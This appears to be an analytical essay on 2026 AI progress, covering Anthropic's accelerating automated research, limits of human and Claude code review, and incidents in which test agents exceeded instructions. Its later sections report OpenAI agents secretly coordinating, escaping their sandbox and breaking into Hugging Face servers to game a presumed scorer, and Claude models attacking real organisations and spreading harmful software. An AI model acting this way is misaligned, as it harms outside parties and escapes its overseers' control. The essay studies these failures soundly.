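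In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. An independent commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that in August the company still called the risk from automated research low, but with less conviction, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. A test can no longer help predict what the next model will be able to do once every new model gets nearly full marks.

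The public can't check most of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing what drives the acceleration would give others a roadmap. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

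This reason may be sincere, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public. METR's independence offers some protection, because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models.

Much of the public's uncertainty about Anthropic therefore comes from secrecy rather than from machines too complex to understand. Disclosure would reduce that uncertainty. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

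Experts had again expected slower progress. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. As in the forecasting tournaments, the experts misjudged the pace of progress rather than how the models would behave.

### How much of the work people read

A doubled pace doesn't show whether people still understand what the models produce. In principle, they can understand the code. Anthropic counts code as good only if it works and another engineer can understand and build on it. Many of its staff, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026.

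Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' changes, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take her eight hours. She could instead read faster, read only some of the changes, or let them wait. *When AI builds itself* doesn't report what share of the merged code a person has read.

Anthropic has a Claude reviewer check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. The company tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents if it had checked every change. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review, though about two-thirds of the bugs would still have got past both.

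The test doesn't show how well Claude would review code without people. It included only bugs that people had missed, so it doesn't show how often Claude misses bugs that people catch. Anthropic also describes the faulty code as its engineers' work, and Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in its own code.

Anthropic also measured Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, which rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the model clearly completed the task and nobody had to correct it. Corrections become less frequent when the work improves, but also when engineers supervise it less carefully, and the judge might not notice what they missed. Less careful supervision probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the rise is so large and the models also improved on tests that don't involve an engineer. Still,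 a falling rate of corrections can't show that people understand the work.

People may not always need to read every fix. The engineer in charge of the 800 fixes could be confident that they worked without reading them all, because the number of errors fell by a factor of a thousand. Reading them at 15 minutes each would have taken 200 hours, or about five weeks of work. But the error count would not have revealed a fix that hid an error instead of correcting it, or one that opened a security hole.

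Reading a random sample would help with such faults. If a reviewer reads 400 changes and finds serious faults in 8, she can estimate that about 2% of all the changes are seriously faulty, give or take 1.4 percentage points. This predicts average quality well, but she still doesn't know which of the unread changes are faulty. If each change affects only a small part of a website, the company can probably repair the damage later. A fault in the code that rewards a model during training is more serious, because the model may learn the wrong aim, and fixing the code afterwards doesn't change what the model has learned.

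Reading every line of the code would protect a company from some surprises, because it would know how it had trained a model. It could still be surprised by the training's effect on the model. The insecure-code experiment shows how badly people can misjudge the effect of examples they have read.

Some of Anthropic's employees say they are already losing track of their work. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose to publish these individual remarks, so they don't show how common the experience is. But the company expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review Claude's. Engineers who stop writing code may gradually become worse at reviewing it.

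The pace also makes it harder to study the models. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that Anthropic trained in 2026, with training runs that ended in July, August–September and September–October. Two of these runs apparently finished during METR's eleven weeks at the company. So Anthropic was producing new models faster than the outside team could finish its report, even though the team had unusual access and worked on little else.

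## Incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions

A company that can't review everything its models do may learn what they did only afterwards. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, a week after it ended. By early August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported similar incidents.

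### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out any other approach. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

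Some tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that for 30–40% of the programs, the intended weakness doesn't lead to the flag. Agents stuck on such tasks found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others. About 700 joined the attack, taking control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

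Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But METR found that such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. In about 1,300 records, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that tried.

The agents put great effort into getting around the rule about the intended weakness. The clearest limit they respected came from one of them. An agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. METR considers it likely that the agent that vetoed the email took part in the attack itself. Few people would have predicted that it would object to asking for access by email but not to breaking into a company's servers.

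### A mistake about the scorer

The agents had worked out the flags within hours. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check each agent's record and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. So they looked for ways to fool this check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

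OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This complicates the idea that people can predict a capable system's results if they know its goal. Someone who knew that the agents were trying to pass the test, and how OpenAI scored it, would have expected them to submit the flags and stop. To predict the attack, that person also needed to know what the agents would believe about the test. Similarly, a passenger may know that his friend wants to get him to his flight, but he will be wrong about where they end up if the friend has the wrong airport in mind.

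METR's evidence about motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. An AI system made these classifications, and METR had no time to check them carefully. Written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced the behaviour, as it did when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59.

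The messages are easy to over-interpret because they are in English. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) notes that the messages looked eerily like people talking, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a "civilization". Describing the agents this way makes the events easier to follow, but it encourages people to predict the next incident from what humans would do.

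### What people could have foreseen

The incident was a familiar kind of failure. A post discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls it "a textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates this kind of failure with a 2016 example in which a boat circled a lagoon for points.

OpenAI also had information that could have helped it foresee where and when the trouble would start. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and late that month one internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The people who repaired the system did not know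 what the other team had seen. Their repair happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The scale of the attack was harder to foresee. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The agents influenced each other, so tests of single agents would have been a poor guide to what the group would do. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one agent's early success, and over 90% were soon afterwards. A forecaster who treated the 533 agents already active there as independent, each with a 20% chance of joining, would have expected about 107 to join, give or take 9, but at least 480 did.

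OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began with training in which some agents had permission to work together. If so, the communication resembles the CoinRun agent's mistake, since the agents kept using a skill in a setting where their trainers did not want it.

Even afterwards, the attack was hard to study. METR's records were often many millions of tokens long. If the 1,300 records averaged only a million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 36 working years to read them. METR had six days at OpenAI, so it had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. The copies made errors that METR did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that some of their reports were deliberately misleading.

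### Three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Four of the six affected the same organisation. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

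In each case, the models' task was to break into a fictional company's machines and find a flag. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, and they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

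- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software on the open internet, where 15 real systems ran it. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable outside a simulation, but then convinced itself that it was in one, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

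Nobody at Anthropic had foreseen that the internet connection would be open. Given that mistake, the agents' first steps were predictable, because an agent told to attack whatever it finds will probably attack a real system it believes is fake. Their later steps were not predictable, since three models from the same company did three different things. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and says it found no sign of a model pursuing its own goals.

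### Unsanctioned actions in a government test

AISI tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately gives them access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters. Between July 25 and 28, it ran agents 122 times on two cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and 2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, harmed nobody.

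According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The agents therefore exceeded what the institute intended without breaking a stated rule. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. The professional testers misjudged this despite having a recent example of the same kind of failure. On July 21, four days before the tests began, OpenAI had publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

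### Misconfigured tests and human error

One response to these incidents is that people were at fault. Scribner (2026) reports in *What "RSI" means* that some industry figures blame the companies for such episodes. Anthropic left a connection open, AISI did not spell out its rules, and OpenAI missed early warnings.

OpenAI had also left out protections that it gives its customers. It later found that, during ExploitGym, a model can try to compromise its surroundings less than a hundredth as often when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it improved that monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

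These errors do more to explain how the agents could do harm than why they tried. OpenAI had tested its barriers, but the agents got past them through previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's three models worked from the same false information, but only one stopped after identifying its target as real.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when there are many agents. If one agent in 50 would try to break out without the protections, and one in 5,000 with them, the number trying among 20,000 agents falls from 400 to 4. If agents can recruit each other, one may be enough to start a larger attack.

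People will also keep making mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had good reasons to be careful, and all three had incidents between April and July. A forecast of agents' behavior is of limited use if it applies only to tests that people have set up correctly.

### From cases to rates

The events of July show that AI agents can attack an outside company without instructions to do so, but these cases give little idea of how often this happens.

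Anthropic's figures amount to about one run in 23,500 and AISI's to about one in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. Much of the difference may come from differences in the tests and in what was counted. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real system, while AISI counted attempts, none of which would have met Anthropic's standard.

The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic discovered its April incident only because OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted a search. If companies run ten times as many agents, they should also expect about ten times as many incidents, even if each agent is no more likely to cause one.

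The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exceed their instructions more often. Anthropic's newest model behaved best of the three, but the company warns against drawing conclusions from three separate incidents. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. However, training had rewarded some of the cheating, so the increase may reflect learned behaviour more than greater capability. Measuring the effect of capability requires giving successive models the same tasks under the same conditions.

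METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether such behaviour emerged suddenly and which training produced it, and that this work could take weeks or months.

None of these systems was redesigning itself. The agents at OpenAI built tools and passed on what they had learned, but they did not change their own weights. OpenAI has kept the research model behind most of the attack and restricted access to it, so investigators could test the same version if the company allowed it. If a system kept rewriting itself, the version that misbehaved might no longer exist unless someone had saved a copy.
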